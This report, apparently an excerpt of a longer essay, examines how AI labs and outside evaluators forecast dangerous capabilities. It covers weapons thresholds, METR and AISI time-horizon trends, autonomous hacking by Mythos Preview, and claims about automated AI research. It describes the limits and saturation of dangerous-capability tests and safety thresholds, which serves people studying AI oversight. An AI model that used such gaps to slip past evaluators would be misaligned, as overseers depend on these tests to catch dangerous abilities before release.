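The forecast still worked reasonably well as a warning. OpenAI had already put early versions of its safeguards into o3 and used them to fix problems in its software and its human reviews. It also had a commercial reason to avoid the High label, which obliges it to restrict what a product will do. It was aiming for a very low error rate, so it had to act before it had proof. Dataconomy quotes Heidecke as saying that 99% would not be sufficient and that OpenAI needed "near perfection".

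Anthropic had made a similar decision a month earlier. It had ruled out that any previous model had crossed the threshold, but it could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4, so it released the model with stronger safeguards against weapons misuse. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated that model as reaching the lower of its two weapons thresholds, for known weapons. In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one, for new weapons.

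The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden large improvement in advance. Even a test that correctly places today's model below a threshold is little help in predicting the next model's ability, unless that ability grows smoothly. Biology has no long public series of results that would show whether it does, but there are such series for software and hacking, using a measure that METR introduced in 2025.

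### METR's time horizon

METR rates a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task that it completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a script. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a trading program run 30 times faster. They collected more than 800 timed human attempts, ran each model about eight times on each task, and fitted

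*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, *h* is the model's horizon and *β* sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%.

The horizon for 80% success was four to six times shorter than the one for 50%. If it is five times shorter, *β* is about 0.86, and the model should complete 36% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon and 12% of those ten times as long. It would reach 99% success only on tasks about 200 times shorter than that horizon. METR had too few tasks to check success rates that high.

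Horizons grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025, doubling every 207 days (95% range 166 to 240). Kwa and colleagues extrapolated this trend and estimated that models would reach a horizon of 167 hours, a month of full-time work, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They warned that the trend might have sped up, since the doubling time estimated from 2024 models alone was 143 days.

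The date depends on choices unrelated to AI progress. By the formula for a date error, requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds 14 to 18 months at the long-run rate. The choice of whom to time matters more. On a small set of fixes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintained it, and the models' results matched the contractors' times. Using the maintainers' times would move the date by 16 to 28 months.

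To test the trend against later models, the table projects both doubling times forward from o3, using METR's earlier figure of 1 hour 32 minutes, which *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists beside the result for GPT-5. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), and the one for Claude Mythos comes from *Anthropic Mythos, AI, and Cybersecurity*, by the security company Flare.

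| Model | Released | Measured horizon | Projected at 207 days per doubling | Projected at 143 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 2 h 14 min | 2 h 39 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 50 min | 3 h 13 min | 4 h 30 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 16 h | 5 h | 8 h 40 min |

The long-run trend predicted GPT-5's time horizon almost exactly, but its prediction for Mythos Preview, eight months later, was too low by a factor of three. Between o3 and Mythos Preview, the horizon doubled about every three and a half months. At that rate, it would reach one month in the spring of 2027. Even if growth returned to the long-run rate after April 2026, the horizon would reach one month around March 2028, a little before the earliest date in the original range.

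Part of the jump may come from a change in the test. *METR time horizons now 10x year* explains that in early 2026 METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, which also made its estimated rate of progress much higher. But progress sped up on another measure too. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its general index rose almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before.

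Some forecasters had expected even faster growth. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) said that very fast progress might have produced a horizon of eight hours by then, more than three times GPT-5's. A commenter on tdo's post read the steepest curve in *AI 2027*, a widely discussed scenario, as predicting an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. Mythos Preview reached only three hours, in April 2026. Measured horizons fell between METR's long-run trend line and the boldest predictions.

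Successive doublings also may not be equal steps. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks and estimated how hard each task was for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's scale counts both as a tenfold gain. GPT-4, at 4 minutes, was near the start of the easier range. Growth sped up after models passed 30 minutes, though a forecaster might have expected it to slow because difficulty was rising faster. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, but they note that 29% of the human times are experts' estimates or similar substitutes for valid timings.

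By mid-2026 METR was running out of sufficiently hard tasks. In June METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests. The results were consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, and METR thought the model could probably not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it needed other evidence to judge this, including information from Anthropic. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, had warned in April that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. A lab that uses such a test as a warning needs to know what a model cannot do, and it can no longer learn that from a test the model nearly completes.

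### Hacking

In December 2025 OpenAI warned that its upcoming models might reach the High level of hacking capability, and said it was planning as though each new model could. In February 2026 it classified GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, at that level. As with ChatGPT agent, it did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could carry out an attack from start to finish.

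OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that within six months, on 7 August 2026, preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might have hacking abilities at Critical, the level above High, and that the company moved work on the model into more secure computing environments. A Critical ability requires safeguards during development, so a warning before release can still be late. OpenAI does not say how long Astra may have had the abilities before the tests detected signs of them.

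The restrictions had a limited effect on research as a whole. In the following week, the computing power used for one type of training on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but OpenAI's researchers offset about 85% of the drop by shifting computing power to other models.

Outsiders have a better series of measurements for hacking than for biology. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, measures time horizons on self-contained hacking tasks at 80% success. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI revised this to 4.7 months in February 2026. A tenfold increase would take about 27 months at the first rate and 16 at the second, so within three months the projected date for that increase moved almost a year earlier.

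Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. The earlier estimate had looked stable because the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. That check measures how much the past trend depends on each model, but it can't show whether the next model will follow the trend.

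AISI's tests were also near their limit. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, successes on six different tasks show with 95% confidence only that a model can solve at least 61% of such tasks. They don't show how it would do on a task lasting a week.

AISI had to limit each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to calculate a horizon, because the models succeeded too often without the limit. The limit makes results comparable over time, but the results understate what an attacker with more money could do. On AISI's larger exercises, which simulate attacks on small company networks, models could use up to 100 million tokens and would probably have improved further with more. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one exercise in six of ten attempts and another, which no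 model had finished before, in three of ten. These networks had no active defenders, and the model started with access to them.

### How far ahead of trend Mythos Preview was

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. This is the clearest leap in a dangerous ability so far, and Anthropic restricted the model even though none of the four thresholds in its policy covers hacking.

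Some critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tested this by combining about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw, for example by turning a memory error into control of the computer. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

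A lab that tests every three months and needs another three to install safeguards has to allow for six months of progress. If it had relied on the trend to predict when this level of ability would arrive, its safeguards would have been a month late, because the ability arrived seven months ahead of the trend. The lab would have had three months to spare at the lower end of Epoch AI's range and been seven months late at the upper end.

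But this comparison was made after the event. Epoch AI built the index in June, partly from new tests that could still tell the strongest models apart. One reason GPT-5.5 had seemed equal to Mythos Preview was that scores on many older tests were near the maximum. Another was that some testers had used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Someone forecasting in March would have had a worse index and no way to know which version Anthropic would release.

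The evidence on *finding* flaws is much less clear. Twenty-one notable organisations reported 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than their 2025 level, and 262% more in May. The rise could reflect a far better model, but it could also reflect more searching, which would find more flaws even with an older model, because Anthropic was providing up to $100 million of free use. In a hard test of the model cited by Epoch AI, Mythos Preview found just one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of networking software whose maintainers had already used several AI tools on it. The model's practical advantage may lie more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious than in finding more flaws.

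Security professionals made the same point. One early user of Mythos told Insurance Journal (*Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated*, 2026) that for months, if not years, AI had already been finding more flaws than researchers could handle. The article also cites evidence of real danger. On 11 May, Google announced that it had caught a major criminal group using AI to find an unknown flaw and planning to exploit it on a mass scale.

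An attack requires both finding a flaw and exploiting it, so a forecaster should ask which step was limiting attackers. If models could already find more flaws than anyone could use, the jump in their ability to exploit flaws removed the main obstacle, and an average of the two abilities would understate the increase in danger.

### Research automation

OpenAI's forecasts about research are the only ones in the record with dates. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that AI would do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and that a stronger automated researcher would follow by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that "according to our measurements" it had reached the first goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction,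 including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI set the goal, defined it, measured the results and announced the outcome. Its definition specifies no success rate and no limit on human help. In the published results, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. That is compatible with working "under human direction", but eight hours is one working day, so those results do not show how often agents succeed on tasks lasting several days.

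Much of the other evidence measures how much agents are used rather than what they achieve. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. An agent that spends a day on a failed experiment adds as much to this figure as one that succeeds. The number of experiments per researcher was also at a record high, but the company had far more computing power than in 2025, which made it more tempting to run them.

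In November OpenAI published a second round of measurements in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises the estimates of how often agents completed a task without human help.

| Type of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
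| Tasks that take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

From August to mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users.

If the odds of success on both groups kept growing at the same rate, the two figures would each reach about 92% by March 2028. Two measurements are too few to establish that they will, and tasks of at most eight hours would still be a weak test of an automated researcher. As OpenAI cautioned, the trend may also partly reflect which jobs researchers give to agents. If half the jobs were monitoring and half were serving code, with the success rates above, the average would be 52%. If monitoring then grew to 70% of the jobs, the average would rise to 63% even if the agents got no better at either. Monitoring was among the uses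 that grew notably between January and August. The trend could also understate the agents' improvement, if researchers gave them harder jobs as trust increased.

In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It is a share of all the work, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%, which is a success rate on the jobs that researchers chose to delegate and could be high even if agents led very little of the research.

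OpenAI's incentives are mixed because automated research is both a product it wants to build and a danger it tracks under its safety policy. Declaring the goal met therefore both advertises progress and raises an alarm. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a post at the same time calling on AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

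Outside tests used a higher standard, and models did less well on them. No model met the staff standard in Epoch AI's November test, although the tasks came from a research organisation rather than an AI lab. In September, before Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) found that Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

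Two months after METR made that assessment, Anthropic declared that its own research threshold had been met. The declaration is consistent with METR's assessment because an expected doubling in the pace of AI progress is enough to meet the threshold. This is the only case in the record where a forecast directly triggered a threshold. The forecast's accuracy will depend on how fast models improve over the coming months and on whether AI caused the speed-up. The cause will be much harder to establish than the pace.

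### What stays unpublished

Some of the best forecasts may exist only inside the companies. OpenAI runs biology tests throughout training, so it could plot a curve of each model's results, but it published its June 2025 forecast without one. It withheld some details of its safeguards to avoid helping attackers. That concern justifies keeping dangerous test questions secret, but it hardly justifies withholding a probability or a date.

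AISI's February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months was also internal at first. AISI published it only after Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had beaten it, so nobody outside AISI could have scored it in advance. AISI was open about this and did not present the curve as a prediction.

Independent testers also depend on the companies. METR based its judgement of Mythos 5.2 mainly on the model's strong performance on one research task and on Anthropic's answers in a questionnaire and an interview. METR worked without pay and wrote the first draft, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved it. METR had much more internal information for its later assessment, published on 5 November, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

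OpenAI wants the law to require companies to publish their progress towards AI that improves itself, and says it will keep publishing its own voluntarily. Its November measurements used a revised method and came ten weeks after the first set. OpenAI gave no date for the next.
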